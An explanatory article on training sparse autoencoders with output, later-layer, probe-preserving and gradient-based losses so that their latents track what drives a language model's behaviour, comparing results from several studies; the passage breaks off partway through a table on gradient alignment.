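# Training sparse autoencoders so that their features track a model's behaviour

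## What does an ordinary sparse autoencoder learn, and why can it miss what drives behaviour?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a big learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts a person can understand, have applied SAEs to language models since 2023, first to small ones and then to systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. An ordinary SAE is trained mainly to reduce the difference between its rebuilt version of the internal state and the original. This error doesn't measure what the larger network does next. A task-oriented SAE's training loss also includes a target task or the larger model's output.

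The internal state here is the activation, the vector of numbers that a language model holds at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). Single entries of this vector are hard to interpret. For example, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using a separate but overlapping direction for each feature. An SAE is meant to separate these overlapping features.

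### From activation to code and back

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is one latent, whose strength varies with the input. Each column of D is the decoder direction for one latent, and the columns together form the dictionary. There are usually many more latents than dimensions in the activation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. Researchers interpret which feature a latent stands for afterwards, by looking at the texts where the latent is active.

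The standard training loss has two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term is the sum of the latent strengths multiplied by a constant λ, which pushes most latents to zero. A larger λ makes the latents sparser and the reconstruction worse. Training also has to keep the decoder directions at a fixed length, because otherwise shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions could lower the penalty without making the latents any sparser.

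The penalty also shrinks the latents that stay active. Gao and colleagues therefore used a TopK rule, which keeps the k strongest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. This let them drop the penalty and train on the reconstruction loss alone. TopK gave lower reconstruction error than the plain ReLU version at the same sparsity, and the gap widened with scale.

"Downstream" means everything the model computes after the layer where the SAE sits. The gradient of an output with respect to the activation lists how fast the output changes as each coordinate of the activation changes slightly. Researchers ablate a latent by removing its contribution and rerunning the downstream computation to see whether the behaviour weakens. They steer with a latent by adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation to change the output.

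Gao and colleagues used several of these on GPT-2. They computed gradients from a chosen set of next words back to the latents, ranked the latents by activation times gradient, and quickly found one for profanity. Clamping it to negative values produced text with significantly less swearing, though some swearing remained where the model copied from the prompt.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution, p, differs from another, q. It is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all outcomes and equals zero when the two match. For an SAE, p is the model's next-token distribution with the original activation, and q is the distribution with the rebuilt activation in its place. Computing KL divergence therefore requires running the rest of the model, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out, whereas the squared error requires only the two activation vectors.

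### A two-coordinate example

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (3, 0.5), and the model's output is 4 times the second coordinate, or 2. The dictionary has one latent for each coordinate, but the code can keep only one latent.

| Latent kept | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | (0, 0.5) | 9 | 2 | 0 |

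Dropping the first latent adds 36 times as much squared reconstruction error as dropping the second, so reconstruction favours the first. But keeping only the first latent reduces the output to 0. TopK with k = 1 also keeps the first latent, because its activation is 3 and the second's is 0.5. Under the standard penalty with λ = 1, the loss is lowest at a code of (2.5, 0), which shrinks the useless latent a little and sets the useful one to 0. Activation times gradient ranks the two correctly. The gradient of the output is (0, 4), so the product is 0 for the first latent and 2 for the second.

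The example assumes a fixed dictionary. A single latent pointing along (3, 0.5) would reconstruct this activation perfectly and so preserve the model's output. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could have a latent for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent, but would be uninformative. When the dictionary is limited and the coordinates vary independently across inputs, the SAE can't give every activation its own latent, so it drops the second coordinate.

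A sparse autoencoder can also miss a feature that is spread over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a stylised model in which an activation has one stable component along a single direction, plus random variation spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. Even when the total variation is large, each of these directions carries only 1/(k − 1) of its variance. As k grows, the coefficient along each one becomes small, and sparsity suppresses this kind of variation.

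### An earlier result from images

This worry predates the current work on language models, and one of its clearest statements comes from computer vision. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) examines why autoencoders that rebuild images well are often poor starting points for recognising what is in them. Balestriero and LeCun sorted the directions in pixel space by how much of the variance each explains, then trained and tested a classifier on images that kept only some of these directions. On TinyImagenet, a benchmark of small photographs, the classifier reached 45% accuracy with the top directions, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom directions, which explain only 20%.

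They also derived a measure of how well the two goals agree:

alignment(k) = ‖YᵀY Pₖ‖² / ‖YᵀY P‖²

YᵀY records which pairs of images share a label. P holds the principal directions of the image data, in order of decreasing variance, and Pₖ holds the first k of them. The ratio is the share of the label structure that remains when an autoencoder keeps only the k directions that are best for reconstruction. It runs from 0 to 1 and rises with k. For images without backgrounds, the ratio was high even when k was only 20% of the input dimension. For TinyImagenet, it rose only in proportion to k and reached 1 only when k equalled the input dimension. Backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution all lowered the ratio.

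In another experiment, similar to the methods researchers later applied to SAEs, Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of image autoencoders that were identical except that one of each pair also had to classify the image from its internal code. The two could reach the same reconstruction error on both training and test images, while accuracy on a ten-class set ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Adding the classification task therefore barely increased reconstruction error, provided that the code had enough capacity for both tasks.

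None of these autoencoders was sparse, and their inputs were pixels. The image results show that a feature can explain much of the variance in the input without being useful, but the extent to which this happens inside a language model is a separate question. A camera records a blue sky whether or not it is useful for the task, whereas a language model produces its own activations, and these may well be largest where they most affect its output.

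### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so the most direct tests of SAEs use synthetic activations built from known directions. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, placed 256 known features in 64 dimensions. The average number active at once was at most about 8, and in some settings certain features could appear only together with a "parent" feature. He trained 200 SAEs with the standard ReLU-and-penalty design across ten settings. He counted a feature as found if it had its own latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to the feature's direction.

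The SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly. The mean loss (half the squared error) never exceeded 0.0056, for inputs whose average squared length, calculated from the set-up, is roughly 10 to 19. Yet no SAE recovered the full dictionary, and in the best of the ten settings only 3.6% of the features had a match. The median cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest latent was 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting. The codes were also 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. Doubling the training time in one setting raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 runs with a more common optimiser also produced no full recovery, though a third of them had too few latents to achieve it.

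Plascencia's result is strong but narrow. It covers only the oldest SAE design, without the now-common fixes for inactive latents, and the code was ten times too dense, so the SAE failed at sparsity as well as at recovery. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on four newer designs, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and 20 active at a time. When some features were common and others rare, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. TopK recovered 99.9% when every feature was equally frequent, so the failure is not inevitable. With uneven frequencies, the SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent features. This is a problem for anyone looking for a rare behaviour, because a feature that seldom fires adds little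 to the average error, however decisive it is when it does fire.

The SAE design that reconstructs activations best can even have worse latents than one that reconstructs them poorly. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger synthetic test with 16,384 features, including correlated and hierarchical ones. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error, had the best reconstruction but poor latents. Matryoshka SAEs, in which smaller subsets of the latents must each reconstruct the activation on their own, had the best latents but poor reconstruction. As the true directions overlapped more, the Matching Pursuit SAEs fit the overlap, so they explained more of the variance while matching the true features less well.

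Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models with part of each SAE frozen at, or held close to, random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. Their remaining parts were still trained, so the results don't show that SAEs learn nothing. But a dictionary can evidently score well on common metrics even with the wrong directions in it.

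### What happens in language models

Real activations have a lopsidedness that resembles the two-coordinate example. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured ten language models and found that a single direction holds 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. The cause is a handful of enormous values that models write into a few dimensions. If w is the share of variance along that direction, the unexplained variance splits into two parts:

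total = w × (unexplained share along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere)

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost exactly, so the first part is close to zero and the second is multiplied by 1 − w. The SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the overall variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

Unlike the first coordinate in the example, the dominant direction affects what the model does, because models use these huge values to steer attention towards particular tokens. Delisle and Tan therefore kept the direction but let it bypass the SAE, which they trained on the remainder. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the error on that remainder fell by about a third. Across the models where the direction dominates, putting the SAE's reconstruction into the model did up to 44% less damage to its predictions, which shows that the ordinary SAEs had been losing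 information that the models use.

The SAEs that people download may be less affected by this, because many developers already normalise activations or discard the extreme ones before training. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside the dominant direction was typically only 2–5% higher than the headline figure, while for the newer Gemma Scope 2 it was about double. Normalising removes one large distortion, but the loss still weights directions by variance, so a small feature with a large effect remains at a disadvantage.

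The best counter-evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who replaced GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how much its predictions worsened. When they fixed the number of active latents at 128 and varied only the size of the SAE, squared error followed a clean power law with both KL divergence and the increase in next-token loss. Runs on GPT-4 gave consistent results, although the team had less confidence in them. Within this one family, SAEs that reconstructed activations better also preserved the model's behaviour better, even though their training loss had no behavioural term.

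The relationship between squared error and damage to the model's predictions has limits. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs damaged predictions less than other designs did at the same squared error. They also found that setting k too high after training made reconstruction substantially worse but had a more muted effect on predictions. The relationship fails altogether for SAEs that learn from the model's output instead of the activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) describes these SAEs as generally having high reconstruction error but low KL divergence.

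A high downstream score can overstate how well an SAE preserves a model's performance. Researchers often report the share of performance preserved relative to setting the activation to zero, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction can score well. The 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this measure, but with its reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

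Gao and colleagues' power law also describes loss averaged across general text, where a feature that governs one uncommon behaviour has little effect. A bigger SAE can improve the average for a long time before one of its latents represents that feature, if one ever does. The counter-evidence therefore supports reconstruction as a reasonable default for building a broad inventory of a model's features, but gives much less support for using it to find the few that decide a particular output.

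Methods for that second purpose usually keep the ordinary loss and add a term. A predictive loss penalises the SAE's errors in predicting something other than its input, such as the model's output, a later layer or a label. A contrastive loss pulls the codes of similar examples together and pushes those of dissimilar ones apart. A gradient-alignment loss aligns the dictionary with the directions in which the downstream output, or the loss on a task, changes fastest.

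## What can the autoencoder be trained to predict instead of its input?

The most direct alternative to the input is the larger model's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to predict it in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They called the method end-to-end training because the loss is computed at the model's output instead of at the SAE's own layer. Later work has tried targets closer to that layer, such as the sparse code of the next layer or the predictions of simple classifiers fitted to the activations.

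### Matching the model's output

One training step starts with a normal run of the language model on a passage of text. This gives a next-token distribution at each position and, at the layer under study, an activation. The SAE encodes the activation and rebuilds it. The rebuilt vector then takes the original's place, and the remaining layers run on it with frozen weights, which gives a second next-token distribution. The loss is

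L = KL + λ‖z‖₁

where KL is the divergence between the two distributions and the second term is the usual sparsity penalty on the code z. Backpropagation carries the gradient of this loss through the frozen layers to the SAE, and only the SAE's weights change.

This loss does not compare the rebuilt activation with the original. In the earlier two-coordinate example, end-to-end training would therefore keep the second latent, which reconstruction training drops.

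Braun and colleagues also trained a second variant, which has to match the model's activations at every layer after the SAE:

L = KL + λ‖z‖₁ + (β / (N − l)) Σₖ ‖âₖ − aₖ‖²

Here N is the number of layers, l is the layer where the SAE sits, and the sum runs over the layers after l. The activation at layer k is aₖ in the normal run and âₖ in the run with the SAE, and β sets the weight of the term. The sum still excludes the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can drop any information that the later layers don't use.

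They tested both variants on GPT-2 small, at layers 2, 6 and 10, with some runs on a one-million-parameter model of children's stories. Each GPT-2 dictionary started with 46,080 latents. The table gives the average number of active latents per token for SAEs that damage the model's predictions by similar amounts, with the rise in next-token loss in brackets. (GPT-2's own loss on this text is 3.139.)

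| Layer | Ordinary SAE | Output only | Output and later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5 (0.016) | 33.4 (0.020) | 36.2 (0.015) |
| 6 | 69.4 (0.144) | 27.5 (0.145) | 36.8 (0.124) |
| 10 | 162.7 (0.122) | 62.3 (0.131) | 70.2 (0.144) |

The end-to-end SAEs needed roughly half as many active latents as the ordinary SAE, or fewer. They also used less of the dictionary. At layer 6, about 26,000 latents of the ordinary SAE ever fired, compared with 22,000 for the output-only version and 15,000 for the one that also matched later layers. Braun and colleagues enlarged the ordinary SAE's dictionary by two thirds and, separately, doubled its training data, but neither change noticeably improved the trade-off between sparsity and performance.

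Some of the saving seems to come from merging latents whose differences don't affect the model's behaviour. In one region of the layer 6 dictionaries, the ordinary SAE had separate latents for "by" in "goes by", "led by", "Directed by", "killed by" and several other phrases. The later-layer variant's latents responded to "by" or "from" in many different contexts.

To check whether the new latents were harder to understand, the team had GPT-4 Turbo write an explanation of each latent from its five strongest examples, then had GPT-3.5 Turbo use the explanation to predict the latent's strength on other text. They scored about 200 latents per SAE. Scores for the later-layer variant and the ordinary SAE did not differ when the two had similar numbers of active latents. When they had similar effects on the model's predictions, the later-layer variant scored higher by 0.08 at layer 2 and 0.10 at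 layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. The team call the score an imperfect measure, but it gives no sign that the gain in efficiency made the latents harder to interpret.

Across the three layers, the end-to-end versions took between 2 and 3.5 times as long to train as the ordinary SAE. At layer 6, training on one A100 GPU took 4 hours 45 minutes for the ordinary SAE and about 11 hours 20 minutes for each end-to-end version.

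One objection is that an SAE trained on output divergence is bound to do well on a test of output. Braun and colleagues accept that they optimise for something close to the measure, but argue that this is the right thing to optimise because an explanation of a network should account for the network's performance. Their argument holds only if the SAE achieves that performance in the same way as the original model.

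### The same output by a different route

An SAE trained to reproduce the model's output may not show how the original model computes that output. The later layers are frozen, but the SAE can still learn to give them unusual inputs. For example, it could write along a direction that a later layer normally uses for another purpose, or doesn't use at all, and still get the right next word. The latents would then explain the model with the SAE patched in, and mislead anyone who wanted to understand the original.

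Braun and colleagues found signs of this in the output-only version. It left the activations at each later layer much further from the originals than the ordinary SAE did, even though the final predictions were about equally good. Two output-only SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different dictionaries, while two ordinary SAEs learned similar ones. This suggests that many sets of latents can produce the same output.

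In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) finetuned one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Google's two-billion-parameter model, on output divergence alone and another on both divergence and squared error. The two SAEs had virtually the same effect on the model's next-token loss, but the one trained without the squared-error term had much higher squared error. Here too, output divergence hardly constrains the activation, so a second term is needed to constrain it.

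Adding the later-layer term brought errors in the late layers down to almost exactly the ordinary SAE's level, and dictionaries from different seeds agreed again. The agreement between seeds is the stronger evidence that the term helps, because the loss directly penalises later-layer errors but has no term that rewards agreement.

Both end-to-end SAEs reconstruct the activations at their own layer less accurately than the ordinary SAE does. At layer 6, excluding the first token, the ordinary SAE's outputs had on average 92% of the original length, against 56% for the later-layer variant and 31% for the output-only one. Part of this shrinkage is harmless, because GPT-2 rescales its activations to a standard size before each later block uses them, so a vector that is too short can have nearly the same effect. Normalising the vectors before comparing them removed much of the error, but the three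 SAEs still ranked in the same order, and both end-to-end versions got the directions wrong more often than the ordinary SAE.

It was reasonable for the later-layer variant to rebuild one of those directions poorly, because the direction has little effect on the model's output after the first token. It is the largest direction of variation at layer 10, and the kind of dominant direction that Delisle and Tan measured in other models. The variant rebuilt it almost perfectly at the first token, where its values are enormous (a correlation of 0.996), and poorly everywhere else (0.262). When Braun and colleagues replaced this component in the original model with its value on unrelated text, at all tokens after the first, the output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other of the top 30 directions. The ordinary SAE still rebuilt the component faithfully, and had a cluster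 of 593 latents pointing partly away from it, in a region where the later-layer variant had 2.

The later-layer term addresses much of the objection for ordinary text, but it doesn't show what happens when a researcher intervenes. Autoencoders trained from two different seeds can alter the model's later computation in the same way, and activations that match on an unmodified passage need not match after someone removes a latent. Matching whole activations at later layers may also bring back features that have little to do with the output, a drawback acknowledged in the paper that introduced the term.

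Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set a stricter standard. The team, which includes two of the people behind end-to-end SAEs, split a model's weights into small components rather than its activations into latents. On each input, removing the unneeded components in any combination must preserve the output, even when an adversarial search picks the combination that does the most damage. A component that gave the right output only through a lucky arrangement of the others should fail this test. On a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, they report that their method performed better than end-to-end-trained alternatives when the evaluation set-up differed from the training set-up. The model is small and the decomposition is of a different kind, but the result suggests that the later-layer term did not fully resolve the concern about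 reaching the right output by a different route.

### How much a short finetune recovers

Longer training steps are only one reason that end-to-end training takes more computation. An ordinary SAE trains on stored activations, which researchers can shuffle and reuse for many SAEs, and collecting them requires running the model only up to the layer being studied. End-to-end training requires running the whole model every time, on whole passages in order. Karvonen estimates that for six SAEs at a middle layer, these differences together multiply the computation for collecting activations by as much as 48.

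His alternative is to train on squared error as usual and switch to a mixed loss for the last 25 million tokens:

L = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α·KL)

On each batch, α equals the squared error divided by the divergence, so the two terms are equal and the total stays on the scale of the original loss. This keeps an existing sparsity penalty roughly in balance without retuning. Unlike Braun's later-layer variant, this loss trains the SAE to reconstruct the original activation at its own layer.

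The finetune closed 20–50% of the gap in next-token loss between the patched and the original model. Karvonen also compared it with SAEs trained on both divergence and squared error throughout, giving each method a total of 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, the finetune matched or beat training on both losses throughout with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, and took about half the time. With 20 active latents, it did worse and had not finished converging. With 160, training on squared error alone was as good as training on both losses throughout, so the benefit of an output loss seems to depend on how few latents can be active.

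Karvonen's other experiments suggest that much of the damage has a simple cause, which may explain why 5% of the training can achieve as much as all of it. A rank-2 update to the SAE's weights, about the smallest adjustment possible, captured more than half of the finetune's benefit. A small correction layer placed after the SAE captured about 60%. Adding that layer to an already finetuned SAE gave almost no further benefit, so all three methods apparently fix the same error.

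A lower output loss is therefore not enough on its own to infer a better set of features. If a slight correction to an existing dictionary provides most of the gain, then most of the gain can't come from discovering many latents that the ordinary SAE had missed. Such a correction is less likely to explain Braun's counts of active latents, since those SAEs learned visibly different dictionaries.

Karvonen tested the latents themselves on SAEBench, a suite of interpretability tasks, with mixed results. For ReLU SAEs, the finetuning improved scores on probing for known concepts with single latents and on changing one fact about an entity, such as a city's location, without disturbing others. It made the SAEs worse at removing a spurious cue from a classifier. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and nearly the reverse. SAEs trained fully end-to-end scored notably lower on several tasks, despite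 similar next-token loss.

Karvonen offers two explanations for the low scores. The first is that the training data was unshuffled, so each batch contained many related tokens. A finetuning run with batches 16 times larger changed the scores very little, which is weak evidence against this explanation, but he didn't repeat the test for full end-to-end training. The second is that the model's real internal features may be more tangled than the benchmark's concepts, so a more faithful SAE would score worse. That could be true, but the same argument could be used to explain almost any low score.

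### Predicting the next layer's code

Running the rest of the model at every training step uses the most compute, and training the autoencoder to predict a target one layer away avoids this. Most of what the next layer's activation contains may be irrelevant to the model's output, so predicting that activation could have the same problem as predicting the input. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) instead uses the next layer's sparse code as the target, after first making that code relevant to the output.

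They train one transcoder per layer. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but its decoder predicts the activation at the following layer instead of rebuilding its input. In a first phase, each transcoder learns this ordinary task with 64 active latents, except the last, which learns to reproduce the model's output distribution. The second phase cuts the number of active latents to 32 and works backwards:

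1. The last layer's transcoder trains on output divergence again, now with the smaller code. Its weights then freeze.
2. The transcoder one layer earlier encodes its activation and predicts the next one. The frozen encoder turns that prediction into a code.
3. The same frozen encoder turns the model's actual next activation into a code, and the loss is the squared difference between the two codes.
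4. This transcoder freezes in turn, and the procedure moves back another layer until it reaches the first.

Only the last transcoder trains on the output in this phase. Each earlier one learns to produce what the next one uses, so it is trained indirectly for relevance to the output. The comparison with the real activation's code also resembles Braun's later-layer term, but it covers only the part of the activation that the next encoder captures. As a result, earlier transcoders aren't trained to keep information that a later code omits.

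The order in which the layers' transcoders are trained matters. On GPT-2 Large, training them backward, from the last layer to the first, gave a sentiment-steering score of 0.197, against 0.174 for the forward order and 0.160 for a random one. This is probably because, in the forward order, each transcoder learns to predict a code that changes when the next layer is trained.

Predicting an activation as an intermediate step also matters. Kaneko and colleagues tried learning a direct map from one code to the next instead. This produced very concentrated links between latents, but the output divergence averaged 0.185 over eight models, compared with 0.048 for the full method and 0.208 for passing the activation along unchanged. The codes had learned little because the map had done most of the predicting.

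To steer, the team subtracted the average code on negative examples from the average code on positive ones, and added a multiple of this difference to the code at every layer. Because the same multiple can change one method's output far more than another's, they tuned it for each method until steering shifted the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of 0.05 nats per token. They measured every change from the same method's unsteered output, so errors from poor reconstruction were not counted as steering effects.

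The sentiment score is how much steering shifts a classifier's probability that a 50-token continuation is positive, averaged over both steering directions. The truthfulness score is the gain in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions.

| Model | Task | Ordinary SAE | End-to-end SAE | Sparse-to-sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Sentiment | 0.146 | 0.174 | 0.197 |
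| GPT-2 Large | Truthfulness | 0.293 | 0.432 | 0.498 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Sentiment | 0.161 | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Truthfulness | 0.331 | 0.471 | 0.550 |
| Pythia-160M | Sentiment | 0.115 | 0.158 | 0.152 |

Sparse-to-sparse training came first in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and in 12 of them it beat all seven alternatives by a statistically significant margin. The end-to-end SAEs also beat ordinary ones on both tasks in all eight models. This result supports Braun's method because it comes from a separate team and uses a measure that neither loss optimizes directly.

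The truthfulness figures warrant some caution. If they are fractions, a gain of 0.498 means that GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, became about 50 percentage points more accurate after a small shift in its output. Even the ordinary SAE produces a gain of 29 points. Effects this large on a test set of 163 questions should be replicated before anyone relies on them. The sentiment results are more modest and easier to believe. Kaneko and colleagues also acknowledge that equal output shift doesn't guarantee equal precision, since two methods can shift the output by the same amount but have different side effects.

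The new method also made two passes over the training text, while the others made one. A control with the same extra pass but the ordinary next-activation target did much worse at linking latents across layers and at preserving output (on GPT-2 Large, its divergence was 0.068, against 0.046 for the new method). The reported results for that control don't include steering, so the extra training may account for part of the steering gain.

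Training on Gemma-2-2B took 12.3 hours, compared with 8.2 for an ordinary SAE and 50 for an end-to-end one.

### Preserving what a linear probe can find

Researchers often use activations without running the rest of the model at all. They fit a probe, a simple classifier or regression, to find out whether some property is present. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trains SAEs so that probes give the same predictions on the rebuilt activations as on the originals. ("Decoder" here means the probe, not the SAE's own decoder.)

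Let X hold the activations for n tokens, one per row, and let y be a list of target values, one per token. Ridge regression fits a linear probe with a penalty λ on large weights. Its predictions are K_X y, where

K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

The matrix K_X depends only on the activations, so it covers every possible target at once. If X̂ holds the rebuilt activations, the distortion for a target y is

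d(y) = ‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖²

which compares the best probe on the originals with the best probe on the reconstructions, each fitted separately.

Two SAEs can have the same squared error but distort a probe's predictions by different amounts. Suppose two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the probe is a ridge regression with nλ = 1. One SAE reconstructs the first token as (1.5, 0) and the second exactly. Another reconstructs the first exactly and the second as (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and one active latent per token. For a target that marks the first token, the probe trained on the original activations predicts 0.5 on that token. The probe trained on the first SAE's output predicts 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69, so the distortion (the squared difference) is 0.037. The second SAE's distortion is zero. For a target that marks the second token, the two distortions are swapped.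 Deshpande proves that such pairs of SAEs exist for every positive ridge penalty.

Training on d(y) requires a task prior, which sets how much weight each target gets. An isotropic prior weights all directions equally, while a structured prior gives extra weight to chosen ones. The full loss is the sum of the weighted distortion, the squared error and a sparsity term. The squared error is still needed because the distortion stays at zero if every activation is rotated in the same way. A refitted probe can rotate to match, but the frozen model can't, so the rotation would disrupt its computation.

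The prior decides whether this loss can rescue a small but important direction. Deshpande works this out for a simplified case in which the reconstruction can keep only a fixed number of directions, with no sparsity. Dropping a direction of strength σ² costs σ² under squared error and (σ²/(σ² + nλ))² under the isotropic distortion. Take strengths of 9 and 0.25, the squared coordinates of the earlier example, again with nλ = 1. Squared error makes the large direction 36 times as costly to drop. The distortion makes it 0.81 against 0.04, or about 20 times. The gap narrows, but the small direction still goes first, and this holds for any two strengths. Only a structured prior can reverse the order, here by giving the small direction more than about 20 times the weight. (The calculation assumes that the tasks line up with the data's own directions.)

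On synthetic data with a family of weak features to protect, a structured prior cut the distortion for new targets from that family by about a quarter in all ten runs, without reducing reconstruction quality. On GPT-2 small, Deshpande used only the isotropic prior, which cut distortion by 10.6–11.4% in three pairs of runs at essentially equal squared error. Of a large sample of random targets, 67–69% were clearly better and 9–10% clearly worse. Nobody has yet shown that a structured prior can protect a real behaviour in a language model, which is the case of most interest here.

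A property that a probe can find may also be spread across many latents. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, Deshpande fitted probes to only five latents for each of 60 groups of concepts, and the new SAE did very slightly worse than the ordinary one. The loss depends on the whole reconstruction, not on how the code divides it among latents.

### All of the output, or one behaviour

Deshpande's GPT-2 runs also show that SAEs can preserve a model's average output better while doing worse on a particular task. He put the SAEs back into the frozen model and measured its output on 2,048 passages of web text. The new SAEs preserved the output slightly better than the ordinary ones, with 1–2.6% less KL divergence. He also tested the model on indirect object identification, a standard task in which it has to finish a sentence with the right one of two names. The model was less accurate with the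 new SAEs in all three pairs, by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points.

The end-to-end loss averages over text in the same way. Suppose a behaviour shows up on one token in 10,000, and an SAE that omits its feature causes a divergence of 2 nats on each of those tokens. The model's behaviour changes drastically there, but the average rises by only 0.0002, less than half a percent of the 0.048 that remains with Kaneko's best method. An output loss therefore corrects the bias towards large activations but not the bias towards common ones, which Korznikov and colleagues found in ordinary SAEs.

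To preserve one chosen behaviour, the autoencoder needs a loss that targets that behaviour specifically. The simplest option is to compute the output divergence only on prompts that elicit the behaviour, or only on the tokens that express it, such as the two names in the test above. Human-given labels and the gradient of a single output score can also narrow the target.

A narrower target constrains the SAE less. Matching GPT-2's full output fixes about 50,000 probabilities at each position, yet SAEs trained only to match that output still learned different dictionaries from different seeds. The difference between the model's outputs for two names is a single number, which many codes can reproduce, including some unrelated to how the model computes it. A loss for one behaviour therefore needs an added reconstruction or later-layer term even more than a loss on the full output does.

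## How can gradients shape the dictionary?

A single backward pass computes the gradient of a score, such as the difference between the model's outputs for two names, with respect to the activation at the SAE's layer. This gradient estimates how much a given reconstruction error will change the score. Training can use the estimate to avoid running the later layers on the reconstructed activation, which end-to-end training requires.

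### The first-order rule

Let f(x) be any downstream quantity, written as a function of the activation x, and let g be its gradient at x. When the SAE's reconstruction x̂ replaces x, f changes by about

f(x̂) − f(x) ≈ g · (x̂ − x)

The dot product depends only on the part of the error that lies along g. To first order, an error at right angles to g has no effect on f, however large it is.

The same rule gives each latent a score. The reconstruction is a sum of decoder directions dᵢ multiplied by strengths zᵢ, so removing latent i takes zᵢdᵢ away from it and lowers f by about

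sᵢ = zᵢ (dᵢ · g)

In the two-coordinate example, the scores are 0 and 2, so an SAE that keeps the latent with the highest score keeps the small one.

Anthropic's March 2024 *Circuits Updates* applies this formula to an 18-layer language model. The team gave the model the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and took f to be its logit for "basketball" minus its logit for "golf". (A logit is the raw score a model gives a word before converting the scores to probabilities.) They then scored every latent at layer 9 on the token "Jordan". One latent scored clearly higher than the rest, and it fires most strongly on texts with words such as "layup" and "point guard".

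The rule is an approximation, so its usefulness depends on how large its errors are. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson et al., 2024) tested it on GPT-2 by adding random vectors to activations and measuring the change in next-token loss. The length of the added vector only weakly predicted the change, which could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the vector's direction. The vector's dot product with the gradient was generally a better predictor, especially in later layers and for small vectors. SAE errors tend to be at the small end of the tested range, which favours the rule, but they aren't random vectors.

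The rule says nothing useful about KL divergence, which end-to-end SAEs minimise. The divergence from the original output is zero at the original activation and can't go any lower, so its gradient there is zero. For a small error e = x̂ − x, the leading term is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ eᵀGe

G is a matrix built from the derivatives of the model's next-token probabilities. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes it as a natural way to measure distance between activations, and notes that two activations can be close in ordinary distance but far apart under G, or the reverse. The paper doesn't compute G in its experiments. For GPT-2 small, G would have about 590,000 entries per token, compared with 768 for the gradient of a next-token loss or a logit difference.

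### Three meanings of "gradient alignment"

Training can use g in three ways, and "gradient alignment" could describe any of them.

| Use of the gradient | Formula | Used in | Second derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which latents stay active | Keep the k largest values of zᵢ(1 + β·abs(dᵢ · g)) | Gradient SAEs | No |
| Penalising the angle between decoder directions and g | Σᵢ zᵢ(1 − cos²(dᵢ, g)) | Illustration only | No |
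| Matching the gradient at x̂ to the gradient at x | Squared length of ∇f(x̂) − ∇f(x) | Illustration only | Yes |

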